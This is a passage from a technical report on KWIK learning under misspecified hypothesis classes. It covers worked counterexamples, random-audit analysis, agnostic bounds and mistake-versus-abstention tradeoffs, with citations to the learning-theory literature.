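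In reality A starts fights, and both B and C can prevent them. No rule in H says this, because each has only one peacemaker. The enumeration algorithm does the following on the first three evenings:

| Patrons present | Rules predicting a fight | Rules predicting a quiet evening | Output | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB, AC | BA, BC, CA, CB | ⊥ | Fight |
| A and B | AC | AB | ⊥ | Quiet |
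| A and C | AB | None | Fight | Quiet |

After two evenings only AB is left, and it wrongly predicts a fight when A and C come in together. Because the algorithm made a prediction, it receives no label and keeps AB. If A and C come in every night for a year, it makes the same error 365 times. It has used only two of the five ⊥ outputs that its KWIK bound allows, but it can't use the other three, because it outputs ⊥ only when the remaining rules disagree and only one rule remains.

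AB is wrong about only one of the eight possible groups, and at worst that error leads the owner to hire an unnecessary bouncer. But suppose instead that A and C both start fights and only B prevents them. The first two evenings go just as they did in the first bar, and just as they would if AB were true, so the algorithm again keeps AB. When C comes in alone, it predicts a quiet evening, but there is a fight.

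A real owner would notice that the prediction was wrong. If the algorithm also received that label, it would remove AB and have no rules left. When the class is correct, labels revealed after predictions are useless to the enumeration algorithm, because all the surviving rules agree on the answer and the target is one of them, so the label never removes a rule. Balsubramani can therefore treat a protocol that reveals every label as consistent with the original one. But if the class is wrong, the labels that the original protocol withholds may be the only evidence of it.

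### When the labels can expose a wrong class

Li and colleagues note that if the version space is ever empty, the target can't be in H, because no hypothesis fits the labels. However, with two possible labels and no noise, the enumeration algorithm's version space never becomes empty. The algorithm removes hypotheses only after it outputs ⊥, which it does only if some surviving hypotheses predict 0 and others predict 1. Whichever label arrives, the hypotheses that predicted it survive.

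This also means that some hypothesis in H fits every label the algorithm has received, so even a more sophisticated analysis of those labels would find no contradiction.

In the recycling plant example with the 3 cm cartridges, an unsafe 3 cm canister followed by a safe 5 cm one left the halving algorithm with no thresholds. On the same sequence, the KWIK learner outputs ⊥ for the 3 cm canister, learns that it is unsafe, and keeps the thresholds 1, 2 and 3. All three label the 5 cm canister unsafe, so the learner does too, and it never receives the correct label. It will reject every canister from 4 to 9 cm from then on. If a 7 cm and an 11 cm canister come first, the learner instead labels the 3 cm cartridges safe, and they end up in the crusher.

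With three or more labels, the version space can become empty. This happens when the surviving hypotheses disagree on an input and none of them predicted its true label. It can't happen with two labels, because hypotheses that disagree cover both. For example, some rules might label a canister safe and the rest might label it as needing venting. If the worker finds that it contains acid and must not go near the belt, every rule is wrong.

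Real-valued outputs leave even more room for such surprises. In the example of the unknown point in the plane, Li and colleagues remark that the circles from the first two observations must intersect if the target is in H. Two circles that don't touch would show that the target is not in H, even before the third observation that the learner needs to locate the point.

But a learner can also fail to detect that the true concept is missing from its class. Suppose each hypothesis predicts the distance |x − c| from the input x to a fixed point c on a line. If the input 2 has the label 2, then c is 0 or 4, and the two remaining hypotheses predict 8 and 4 for the input 8. A label of 5 would rule out both and reveal the problem. But if the target is actually the straight line x/3 + 4/3, the label at 8 is 4, which fits c = 4. The learner keeps that hypothesis and never outputs ⊥ again. For the input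 100 it predicts 96, while the true label is about 34.7.

The union algorithm would have caught this error, because it also runs a learner for straight lines, and the two learners disagree on the next input. If the label matched neither prediction, the algorithm would remove both learners, showing that the target is in neither class. A second class is therefore useful even if it is also wrong, because when the two learners disagree, the algorithm requests a label that the first learner would never have requested.

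The description of the enumeration algorithm doesn't specify what a learner should output once its version space is empty. Outputting ⊥ for every later input would be cautious, but the limit on the number of ⊥ outputs applies even when the target is missing from the hypothesis class, so a learner that did this forever would violate the KWIK definition. A designer who wants the system to stop in this case has to add that rule from outside the KWIK framework.

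### Learners that don't check the fit

Unlike the enumeration algorithm, the learner for noise-free linear regression doesn't use labels to decide when to output ⊥. It outputs ⊥ if the new input is not a linear combination of the inputs it has stored. Because the stored inputs are linearly independent, some weight vector fits their labels exactly, whatever those labels are, so there is never a poor fit that could trigger a ⊥.

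The coin learner also doesn't check whether its labels are consistent with a fixed bias. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it outputs ⊥ for 185 flips and then stops. A run of 92 heads followed by 93 tails would make anyone doubt that the coin has a fixed bias, but the algorithm still estimates the probability of heads at 0.497 and predicts that number from then on.

Noisy linear regression is similar. Both of the algorithm's uncertainty measures depend on where its earlier inputs lie, not on how well a linear function fits the labels. The algorithm has many more observations than weights, so a bad fit would often show up in the residuals, but large residuals don't make it output ⊥.

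Li and colleagues also describe a union algorithm for noisy observations, which does track errors. If two learners' predicted probabilities differ by more than ε, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and adds each learner's squared error to that learner's running total. After enough disagreements, it removes the learner with the larger total. The proof assumes that one of the two is accurate.

Suppose ε is 0.1, one learner predicts 0.9, the other predicts 0.6, and the true probability is 0.1. Their average squared errors approach 0.73 and 0.34, so the algorithm keeps the second learner and predicts 0.6. If 0.6 were the true probability, the second learner's error would be close to 0.24, so 0.34 is evidence that both learners are wrong. The algorithm misses this because it only compares the learners with each other. A designer could easily add a test that compares a learner's error with the error expected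 if its predictions were correct, because the labels are already available. That test would still stop once only one learner remains, because the algorithm gets labels only when learners disagree.

### Two linear examples

A misspecified linear learner can make arbitrarily large errors. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the doses of two drugs, and the harm to the patient is their product, x₁x₂, so each drug is harmless alone. The learner outputs ⊥ at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), and both labels are 0. These two independent inputs are enough to determine its two weights, so it sets both to 0 and predicts no harm for any combination of doses. Its error is therefore x₁x₂, which grows without limit as both doses increase.

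At (10, 10) the learner confidently predicts 0, but the true value is 100, and at (100, 100) the true value is 10,000. The requested accuracy ε makes no difference, because the learner treats its weights as exact.

Let the approximation error D be the largest gap, over all inputs, between the target and the hypothesis closest to it. In the drug example, the target is far from every linear function, and no finite D exists over all doses. Now suppose that D is small, so the class is only slightly wrong. Do the errors then stay small too?

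For simplicity, let the closest linear function be 0 everywhere, so that the target can take any value between −D and D. The first two inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), and their labels are −D and D. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The label at (1, 0) sets the first weight to −D.
2. The second input differs from the first only by 0.01 in x₂, but its label is higher by 2D. The second weight must therefore be 2D/0.01 = 200D.
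3. At (0, 1) the learner predicts 200D. The truth there may be −D, which makes the error 201D.

If some linear function is never off by more than D and the second input is (1, s) with a small positive s, the learner's error at (0, 1) can reach (2/s + 1)D. When D and s are both 0.01, that is 2.01. An adversary can make the error arbitrarily large by choosing a small enough s. The two inputs count as independent however close together they are, so the learner doesn't output ⊥ again.

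The algorithm for noisy regression would probably avoid this second failure. It has almost no data in the direction of (0, 1), so it would output ⊥ there until it had more. But it would still fail on the two drugs. After enough observations of each drug alone, both uncertainty measures are small for a mixture, and the algorithm predicts no harm.

### A limit for every learner

A better algorithm can't remove these failures in general. If there are infinitely many inputs and the target can be any function, every learner that outputs ⊥ only finitely many times makes errors on some target.

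For the proof, suppose there are two labels and the learner is deterministic. An adversary keeps sending new inputs. Since the learner outputs ⊥ only finitely often, it must eventually predict a label for one of them, x. Two targets that differ only at x would give the learner the same labels before x, so it would make the same prediction for both and be wrong for one of them.

The learner then receives no label, so the adversary can do the same with the next input. If the learner outputs ⊥ at most B times, some target makes it wrong on at least N − B of the first N inputs. With B = 15 and N = 2,000, that is at least 1,985 errors.

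Letting the learner make random choices doesn't remove the problem. If fair coin flips determine the target, every prediction for a new input is wrong with probability 1/2, so the expected number of errors is at least (N − B)/2. Because this is an average over all targets, at least one fixed target must produce at least that many errors on average.

This proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it covers Bayesian methods and neural networks as well as version spaces. It doesn't need a clever order of inputs either, but it does need an unrestricted target, and the target that makes a learner wrong 1,985 times is contrived. A learner may well do fine on the problems it is given in practice, but it can't have a guarantee that covers every target. Any positive result therefore has to assume something about the target or about where the inputs come from.

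In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) kept the adversarial inputs but allowed a nonzero approximation error. The standard framework covers only learners that can represent the environment without error, which they call a major limitation.

Receiving a label after every prediction would help, but it wouldn't restore a fixed limit on errors. Let L be Littlestone's worst-case number of mistakes for a class that contains the target. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) notes that without realizability, the number of errors over T rounds can grow at least in proportion to √(TL), even if the learner sees every label. With L = 4 and a million rounds, this is 2,000 times a constant factor. The paper therefore compares the learner's errors with those of each hypothesis and requires the excess to grow more slowly than T.

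Comparing a learner with the best hypothesis in the class is hard to combine with a ban on errors. According to *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), KWIK learning would be a special case of the paper's model, with an infinite penalty for errors and a finite penalty for ⊥, if the learner saw every label. But if the best hypothesis makes even one error, its total penalty is infinite, and so is that of any learner that makes one error or a million. To compare the two, a designer has to assign a finite penalty to each error. This is easy enough for a misplaced advertisement, but it is less obvious how many stops of the belt are as bad as one burst canister.

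### The cost of a larger class

Memorization avoids the limit because it requires only that the set of possible inputs be finite. Its class contains every function from the inputs to the outputs, so the target can't be missing. For 15 canister lengths, 15 labels are enough, including the one that shows the 3 cm cartridges are dangerous.

Even memorization works only if the input determines the label. If some 8 cm canisters hold gas and others don't, no function of length can label them all correctly. A learner that memorizes the label of the first 8 cm canister will apply it to every other canister of that length. The designers would have to add another measurement, such as weight, which multiplies the number of possible inputs.

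A designer can also enlarge H without including every function. In the three-patron bar, suppose H also allows two peacemakers. After the first two evenings, the learner still has AB and a rule in which both B and C prevent fights. These predict different outcomes when A and C come in, so the learner outputs ⊥ a third time, sees a quiet evening, and keeps the correct rule, which prevents a year of errors.

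The price rises quickly with more patrons, however. With 10 patrons, the numbers are as follows:

| What H allows | Number of rules | Limit on ⊥ outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One instigator, one peacemaker | 90 | 89 |
| One instigator, one or two peacemakers | 450 | 449 |
| Any number of instigators and peacemakers, including none | 58,026 | 1,023 |
| Every function from groups to outcomes | 2^1,024 | 1,024 |

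The first two limits come from the enumeration algorithm's bound of |H| − 1. In the third row, that bound would be far too high because the algorithm never outputs ⊥ twice for the same group, and there are only 1,024 groups. It also never outputs ⊥ for an empty bar, since every rule predicts a quiet evening there.

An adversary can force a ⊥ for each of the other 1,023 groups. It sends the groups from largest to smallest, starting with all 10 patrons, and every evening is quiet. Whenever a new group arrives, everyone in it could still be an instigator and everyone else a peacemaker. Under that rule, only this group and smaller groups within it would fight, and none of those smaller groups has come in yet. It might also be that nobody ever starts a fight. The two rules disagree about the new group, so the learner has to output ⊥. In the worst case, learning with the third class produces only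 one fewer ⊥ than memorization, although the class contains a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

Protecting against a single exception can require just as many ⊥ outputs. Suppose a designer trusts a rule h but suspects that it may be wrong for one unknown input. The natural class contains h and, for each input, a copy of h with the opposite label at that input. Even if h is right everywhere, the learner outputs ⊥ the first time it sees each input, because that input could be the exception. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, so in practice the learner would never run out of new images on which it must output ⊥.

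At the plant, a larger class doesn't raise the worst-case number of ⊥ outputs, because an adversary can already force 15 with the thresholds, as many as memorization needs. On ordinary sequences of canisters, though, the thresholds can need fewer. After a safe 7 cm canister and an unsafe 11 cm one, the threshold learner can answer for 12 of the 15 lengths, while memorization can answer for two. The other ten answers depend on the assumption that the target is a threshold, and a 3 cm cartridge makes one of them wrong. The designers can't keep all ten and also be safe from every exception, so they have to decide which exceptions are plausible enough to justify giving up answers.

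### Random audits

An obvious repair is to check some of the confident answers. Whenever the learner is about to make a prediction, it requests the label anyway with a small probability q. Because this choice is random and comes after the input, an adversary can't tell in advance which answers the learner will check.

If there is no noise, a single audited error proves that the enumeration algorithm's hypothesis class does not contain the true concept. Every surviving hypothesis made the same wrong prediction, so the error empties the version space. Audits therefore let a learner with two labels discover that its class is wrong, which it could never do without them. An audit also catches the error itself if the worker looks at the canister before it reaches the crusher.

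The difficulty is the number of errors made before one is audited. Each error has probability q of being audited, so the expected number of errors up to and including the first audited one is 1/q. With q = 0.01, that is 100 errors, 99 of which go unaudited and do damage. The number could easily be higher, since there is a 5% chance that none of the first 298 errors is audited.

This number doesn't depend on how common the problem is, but the time needed to reach it does. If 4% of the canisters are unrecognized cartridges, the plant sees 80 a day and reaches 100 in a little over a day. If one canister in 100,000 is a cartridge, one arrives every 50 days, and reaching 100 takes almost 14 years. During that time the audits stop the belt about 20 times a day, or 100,000 times in all.

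This arrangement is reasonable if each error does little harm. An owner who occasionally hires an unnecessary bouncer can wait for an audit to find the mistake. If a single error would be catastrophic, the audit has to catch the first one, and the chance of that is q. To catch it with 95% probability, the worker has to check 95% of the confident answers, so the software saves hardly any work.

The wait is longer with noisy labels, because one surprising label is weak evidence. Suppose a coin learner has settled on 0.5 and the true probability is now 0.7. By the earlier formula, 185 audited flips are enough to estimate the new probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. At an audit rate of q = 0.01, collecting those flips takes about 18,500 predictions, and each prediction is too low by 0.2.

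Audits at a constant rate also break the KWIK bound, since the number of label requests grows for as long as the learner runs. A designer might reduce the rate as the learner's record gets longer. But if the total number of audits is finite, the general limit applies again, and some target produces errors after the last audit. Auditing round t with probability 1/t avoids this because the total grows without limit, but so slowly that the expected number of audits in the first million rounds is only about 14.

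But suppose an unfamiliar kind of canister appears after round t, and the learner gets every canister wrong from then on. The chance that no audit has taken place by round t′ is

(t/(t + 1)) × ((t + 1)/(t + 2)) × … × ((t′ − 1)/t′) = t/t′.

This probability falls to one half only when t′ is twice t. After a million rounds without an error, the learner would have to make a million errors before it had an even chance of discovering the first.

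## Agnostic KWIK learning since 2011

A learner that can output ⊥ only a limited number of times cannot be accurate on every target, but it might still be accurate on targets that some hypothesis in H nearly matches. Szita and Szepesvári studied this possibility as agnostic KWIK learning. They showed that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, as in the standard framework. They also found that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even on simple problems.

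A finite class without noise gives the simplest example of such a guarantee. Unless a source is named, the derivations below were worked out independently for this report and may overlap with published results.

### A finite class that is slightly wrong

Suppose the software at the recycling plant has to predict the pressure in each canister, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers don't expect any hypothesis to be exact, but they know the approximation error D, so at least one hypothesis is within D of the true pressure for every canister. The enumeration algorithm would remove that hypothesis at the first label it didn't match exactly. A more tolerant version works as follows:

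1. Keep every hypothesis that is within D of all the labels so far.
2. For a new input, find the highest and lowest predictions among the surviving hypotheses.
3. If these differ by at most 2D, predict the midpoint. Otherwise output ⊥ and receive the label.

With D = 0.1 and surviving predictions of 0.40, 0.52 and 0.58, the range is 0.18, so the learner predicts the midpoint, 0.49. The closest hypothesis always survives because it is within D of every label. Its prediction is between 0.40 and 0.58, so the true pressure is between 0.30 and 0.68, and the learner is wrong by at most 0.19.

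In general, the midpoint is within D of the closest hypothesis, which is within D of the target, so the error is at most 2D. When the learner outputs ⊥, the highest and lowest predictions are more than 2D apart, and no label can be within D of both. Each ⊥ therefore removes at least one hypothesis, and the learner outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. If D is zero, the algorithm is the same as the enumeration algorithm and has the same bound.

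No method can guarantee an error below 2D for every finite class. Suppose H contains only two hypotheses, which predict 0.4 and 0.6 for every input, and D is again 0.1. Whenever the learner outputs ⊥, the label is 0.5, which is within D of both predictions. If new inputs keep arriving, the learner eventually has to make a prediction. The true value could then be 0.3, which is within D of the first hypothesis's prediction, or 0.7, which is within D of the second's. Any prediction differs from one of these values by at least 0.2, which is 2D.

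When labels are noisy, the learner can't rule out a hypothesis just because it fits one label poorly. It has to compare the hypotheses' average errors over many labels, as the noisy union algorithm does.

### What the learner has to know about D

The method above uses D to decide which hypotheses to remove. If the designers set D too low, the learner may remove the best one. Suppose H contains two hypotheses, A and B, and the first two canisters are these:

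| Canister | A predicts | B predicts | True pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Hypothesis A is never off by more than 0.08, so D is 0.08. With this D, the learner predicts 0.56 for the first canister, outputs ⊥ for the second, and removes B. If the designers instead set D to 0.05, the two predictions for the first canister differ by more than 2D, so the learner outputs ⊥ and observes 0.58. This value is too far from A's prediction but close enough to B's. The learner removes A, predicts 0.10 for the second canister, and never outputs ⊥ again.

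The designers can sometimes learn of the mistake from the labels, but they can't count on it. A first label of 0.56 would have removed both hypotheses, since each misses it by 0.06, and the designers would have known that 0.05 was too low.

Setting D too high causes the opposite problem. If D is 0.5 and all pressures lie between 0 and 1, the predictions can never be more than 2D apart, so the learner never outputs ⊥, even though such a high D reflects complete distrust of the class. The guarantee is still met because 2D is so large that any prediction near the middle of the scale satisfies it.

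A learner can also learn a finite class without being given D. Let a hypothesis's misfit be the largest gap between its predictions and the labels so far. For each new input, the learner gives every hypothesis an interval that extends 2 × misfit + ε to either side of its prediction. If all the intervals overlap at one or more points, the learner predicts one of the shared points. Otherwise it outputs ⊥.

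The closest hypothesis has a misfit of at most D, so the learner's prediction is within 2D + ε of it and within 3D + ε of the truth. If the intervals share no point, at least two of them don't overlap, so the label lies outside at least one of these. The misfit of that hypothesis then more than doubles, which can happen fewer than log₂(1 + 1/ε) times per hypothesis because no misfit can exceed 1 on this scale. For ε = 0.01, that is at most six ⊥ outputs per hypothesis.

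For the first canister in the table, this learner outputs ⊥ and records misfits of 0.08 for A and 0.04 for B. For the second, A's interval runs from 0.73 to 1.07 and B's from 0.01 to 0.19. The intervals don't overlap, so the learner outputs ⊥ instead of relying on B.

The designers still don't know how accurate the predictions are. Knowing that the error is at most 3D + ε helps only if they also have an upper bound on D, and labels can give only a lower bound. Even a class that has fitted every label perfectly could be badly wrong on the next canister.

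### Rare exceptions make D large

D is the largest gap over all inputs, so one exception can determine it. If the plant goes back to labeling canisters "safe" or "unsafe", coded as 0 and 1, the 3 cm cartridges make every threshold wrong by 1 for at least one length. So D is 1, and a permitted error of 2 allows any prediction. For yes-or-no predictions, D can only be 0 or 1, so allowing an error proportional to it doesn't help.

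The drug example shows the same thing with real-valued outputs. If both doses lie between 0 and 1 and the harm is their product, the closest linear function is (x₁ + x₂)/3, and D is 1/3. When both doses are 1, the linear learner that predicted no harm is wrong by 1, which is only three times D but equals the greatest possible harm. The agnostic guarantee is useful when a class is slightly wrong everywhere, but much less useful when it is exactly right except in a few cases.

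### Why linear classes can need exponentially many labels

The bound of |H| − 1 is uninformative for infinite classes such as the linear functions. Without noise, a learner needs only d labels to learn an exactly linear target in d dimensions. But Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) report in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a learner in the agnostic framework may need a number of labels exponential in d.

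The reason is that high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly orthogonal vectors than orthogonal ones. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, and d dimensions have room for only d mutually orthogonal vectors. Nearly orthogonal vectors can be constructed by setting each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d with a coin flip. Every such vector has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, one can find about e^(ds²/4) vectors with no dot product above s in absolute value. For s = 0.2 and d = 1,000, this is about 22,000 vectors.

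Suppose the target is 0.5 at one of these vectors, v, and 0 at all the others. The linear function with weight vector 0.5v matches the target exactly at v. At every other vector, its output is at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in absolute value, so D is at most 0.1. This bound holds whichever vector is chosen as v.

An adversary sends the vectors one at a time and labels each one 0. Each new vector could still be the special one, and no prediction is within 0.2 of both 0 and 0.5, so a learner that must keep its error within 2D outputs ⊥ all 22,000 times. With 2,000 dimensions, it outputs ⊥ about 485 million times.

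If the target were exactly linear, a learner that saw labels of 0 at 1,000 independent vectors could conclude that all the weights are zero. With an approximation error of 0.1, it can't conclude this, because the small outputs of 0.5v at the other vectors can fall within the permitted error. Each label then rules out only one possible location for the special vector.

### How much a larger error saves

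*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) used nearly orthogonal vectors in a related problem. The learner chooses which actions to query and observes each reward without noise. It knows only that some linear function of d features is within D of every reward, and it must find an action whose reward is close to the best. If one of k actions has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the learner needs (k + 1)/2 queries on average to find that action.

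Choosing the queries therefore doesn't remove the exponential cost. If the learner may fall short of the best reward by δ, there are features for which it needs at least

½ exp( ((d − 1)/8) (D/δ)² )

queries. For 1,000 features, the formula gives the following:

| Permitted shortfall δ | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 2D | At least 18 trillion |
| 3D | At least 530,000 |
| 5D | At least 74 |
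| 10D | At least 2 |

Lattimore and colleagues also proved that about 4d log log d queries are enough for any set of features if the permitted shortfall is above 2D(1 + √(2d)). With 1,000 features, this is roughly 7,700 queries for a shortfall of about 91D. The lower bound is very weak for shortfalls of 5D or more, so the two results don't establish how many queries a shortfall of 10D or 20D requires.

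The factor √d comes from adding up many small errors. Suppose a learner in d = 100 dimensions has a label for each coordinate vector, and each label differs by D from the value of the closest linear function. To predict the output for a vector whose 100 entries are all 0.1, the learner multiplies each label by 0.1 and adds the results. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to 100 × 0.1 × D = 10D, which is √d times D. A poor choice of queries can amplify errors much more, as with the two nearly parallel inputs in the earlier linear example. Lattimore and colleagues avoid this by using Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem on experimental design, which guarantees that there is a set of queries from which the learner can predict every other reward without giving the observed errors too much weight.

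A KWIK learner can't choose its inputs, but it can still reach an error of about D√d with a polynomial number of labels. Suppose the inputs and the weight vector of the closest linear function all have length at most 1. The learner uses least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Let V be the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over the labeled inputs. The learner outputs ⊥ whenever xᵀV⁻¹x, which measures how poorly the labeled inputs cover x, is above a threshold τ.

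Each ⊥ multiplies the determinant of V by more than 1 + τ. After n labels, the determinant is at most (1 + n/d)^d, so

n ln(1 + τ) ≤ d ln(1 + n/d).

This limits n, because the left side grows faster than the right. The approximation errors in the labels can shift a prediction by at most D√(nτ), and the penalty by at most √τ. The target may differ from the closest linear function by another D. With 10 dimensions and τ = 0.01, the learner outputs ⊥ at most about 6,500 times, and its error never exceeds 9.1D + 0.1, or about 0.19 if D is 0.01. Lowering τ to 0.0001 reduces the limit on the error to about 0.13, but raises the limit on ⊥ outputs to about 1.2 million. Lowering τ further hardly helps, because the part of the error that comes from D grows as τ shrinks.

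This learner doesn't need to know D either, but its owner does, for the same reason as in the finite case.

### Acting on a slightly wrong model

An exploring agent may be able to tolerate errors of this size because it needs a good policy, not an exact model. Szita and Szepesvári showed that KWIK learning still leads to efficient exploration when the approximation error is nonzero, although the resulting policy can only be approximately optimal.

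Small errors can still accumulate over a long plan. Suppose an agent knows how its actions change the state but predicts each reward with an error of up to 2D. It discounts future rewards by γ = 0.99 per step, so its total discounted reward is at most 100 if each reward is at most 1. The estimated value of any policy can be wrong by 2D/(1 − γ) = 200D, so the policy that looks best can be 400D worse than the best policy. For D = 0.001 the loss is at most 0.4 out of 100, but for D = 0.1 it could be 40. Errors in the predicted next states would add to this.

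Lattimore and colleagues give an even weaker guarantee for reinforcement learning with a simulator. They assume that, for every policy, some linear function of d features approximates the long-run value of actions to within D. Their method finds a policy whose loss is of order D√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With 100 features, γ = 0.99 and D = 0.001, this expression equals 100, the most total discounted reward the agent could receive if each reward is at most 1.

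They also studied bandits with noisy rewards that are nearly linear in the features. With k actions and n rounds, their algorithm has a total regret of order

√(dn log(nk)) + Dn√d log n.

The term without D shrinks to zero when divided by the number of rounds, as in the realizable bandit problems of Abernethy and colleagues. The other term does not, so the agent may keep losing about D√d per round, up to a logarithmic factor, however long it runs. Lattimore and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible when the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) gives a regret bound for agents that explore over many episodes, in which the same factor of √d multiplies a measure of how far one step of planning can lead outside the linear class.

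### Settling for average performance

The factor √d disappears if only the average error matters. Lattimore and colleagues point out that when training and test inputs come from the same distribution, ordinary least squares has an average squared error of order d/n + D² after n examples. With enough data, the typical error is therefore about D, whatever the dimension.

The 22,000 nearly orthogonal vectors show why this is so much easier. If each is equally likely, a learner that predicts 0 everywhere has an average error of about 0.00002, because it is wrong only at the special vector, which it will probably not see for a long time. But if the 0.5 there is the reward an agent is looking for, or the harm it has to avoid, only the prediction at that vector matters to the agent.

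*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) takes the average approach to learning a model of a system. Its method alternates between learning and planning and can use any no-regret online learner. It finds a near-optimal policy even if the real system is outside the model class, as long as some model in the class has low training error and the designer supplies a good exploration distribution. Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a helicopter control problem.

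The exploration distribution has to cover the situations that a good policy would encounter. Low training error is not enough, as the least-squares agent in the navigation problem showed. A KWIK learner finds gaps in its data by outputting ⊥, whereas Ross and Bagnell rely on the designer to fill them through the choice of exploration distribution. Having that distribution is probably why they need only a no-regret learner, although Abernethy and colleagues proved that a no-regret learner can't replace a KWIK learner in general.

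Ross and Bagnell measure a policy by its expected discounted cost, which averages over the states and actions the policy encounters. A policy that crashes a helicopter on one flight in 10,000 could still be close to optimal by this measure, unless the designers assign a very high cost to a crash.

Later, researchers also studied what an agent can achieve without trying to model the environment correctly. Gene Li's *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that look for the best policy in a given class, which may not contain an optimal policy for the task. The standard is the best member of the class, as in the agnostic learning of the 1990s.

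*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that when a learner chooses a policy from stored data and its class doesn't contain the true reward function, neither the loss from approximation error nor the loss from limited data can be avoided in the worst case. The lower bound depends on the average squared approximation error rather than the largest error, and it holds even for learners that may output functions outside the class.

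## Allowing a few mistakes, 2010 to 2016

A single exception makes D equal to 1 for a yes-or-no class, so a guarantee for such a class should count errors instead of measuring their size. The research that led to such guarantees first aimed to reduce the number of ⊥ outputs when the class is correct. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, let the learner make up to k mistakes and asked how many ⊥ outputs it then needs.

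They also changed the feedback so that the learner sees the correct label after every round, even when it made a prediction. This makes no difference if the class contains the true concept and no mistakes are allowed (k = 0), but it matters a lot once the learner may be wrong.

### How one mistake replaces many ⊥ outputs

Suppose H contains a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. For each input, the learner counts the surviving hypotheses that predict each label. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 members (the square root of a million), the learner predicts the larger group's label. Otherwise it outputs ⊥.

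Until the first mistake, each ⊥ removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most 1,000 times. If a prediction is wrong, only the smaller group remains, and it has fewer than 1,000 members. The learner then switches to the enumeration algorithm, which outputs ⊥ fewer than 1,000 more times. The total is at most about 2,000, compared with 999,999 when no mistakes are allowed.

With two permitted mistakes, the learner starts with a threshold of 10,000 and lowers it to 100 after the first mistake. It outputs ⊥ at most about 100 times before the first mistake, 100 times between the two, and 100 times after the second, or about 300 times in all. In general, the bound is

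(k + 1) |H|^(1/(k+1)).

Sayedi and colleagues connect this to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to go up one floor at a time, but a second egg lets them skip floors and check the skipped ones after the first egg breaks. The learning problem corresponds to a building with |H| floors and k + 1 eggs. In the best solution, the number of skipped floors shrinks as the drops are used up. When k = 1, a learner that adjusts its threshold in the same way needs to output ⊥ only about √(2|H|) times, which is about 1,414 times for a million hypotheses.

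### Disjunctions and linear separators

Counting a million hypotheses is feasible, but many classes grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose the plant's software records n features of each canister, and a canister is unsafe if it has at least one feature from an unknown list. This rule is a monotone disjunction, and there are 2^n possible lists.

As with conjunctions, a learner that is allowed no mistakes may have to output ⊥ exponentially many times. With 20 features, an adversary can force 184,756 ⊥ outputs by sending every combination of exactly 10 features and declaring each one unsafe.

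Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm that makes at most n/2 mistakes. It sorts the features into dangerous, harmless and undecided:

1. If a canister has a feature known to be dangerous, predict "unsafe". If all its features are known to be harmless, predict "safe".
2. Otherwise, if it has exactly one undecided feature, output ⊥. The label then settles that feature.
3. If it has two or more undecided features, predict "unsafe". If this is wrong, all of them are harmless.

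Each mistake settles at least two features and each ⊥ settles one, so a learner that makes M mistakes outputs ⊥ at most n − 2M times. With n = 20 features, it makes at most 10 mistakes, and its mistakes and ⊥ outputs together total at most 20.

These mistakes are fairly harmless at the plant, because the algorithm errs only by calling a safe canister unsafe. But the guarantee is the same for both kinds of error. If the unknown list contained signs of safety instead, the same algorithm would err only by sending dangerous canisters to the crusher.

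A second version also stores pairs of features of which at least one must be dangerous. It makes M ≤ n/3 mistakes and outputs ⊥ at most 3n/2 − 3M times. *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) showed that for any fixed fraction ε, a polynomial-time learner can make at most εn mistakes while the number of ⊥ outputs grows only linearly with n, but the constant factor is enormous. *The "Knows What It Knows" Learning Model and Extensions* (Flemotomos, 2018) gives a version in which a limit of n/k mistakes comes with a factor of k^(4^(k+1)), or about 10^122 for k = 3. The simpler algorithm outputs ⊥ at most 1.5n times with the same limit on mistakes.

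Demaine and Zadimoghaddam also proved that the number of mistakes can't be reduced much further. If it grows more slowly than n/log n, the number of ⊥ outputs must grow faster than any polynomial. Allowing only five or ten mistakes therefore doesn't make disjunctions over many features easy to learn. With 100 features, the general bound is about 624,000 ⊥ outputs for five mistakes and about 6,000 for ten.

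For linear separators, Sayedi and colleagues assume that every input has length 1 and lies at least a margin γ from the boundary. The margin prevents an adversary from splitting an interval of thresholds forever. Infinitely many weight vectors can fit the labels, so the learner samples some at random to estimate what share predicts each label. If it is allowed k mistakes, the number of ⊥ outputs it needs is on the order of R^(1/k) log R, where R = (1 + √d/γ)^d. For 10 dimensions, a margin of 0.1 and five mistakes, R^(1/5) is about 1,060, and the bound multiplies this by log R and a constant.

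### The extended Littlestone dimension

Sayedi and colleagues' bound depends only on the size of H, but classes of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. If each of a million hypotheses outputs 1 at a different single point and 0 elsewhere, a learner allowed one mistake never needs to output ⊥. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) found the exact worst-case number of ⊥s for any class with two labels and noise-free observations. When k = 0, their result also gives the kind of "dimension" that Li and colleagues had asked for in 2008, at least for such classes.

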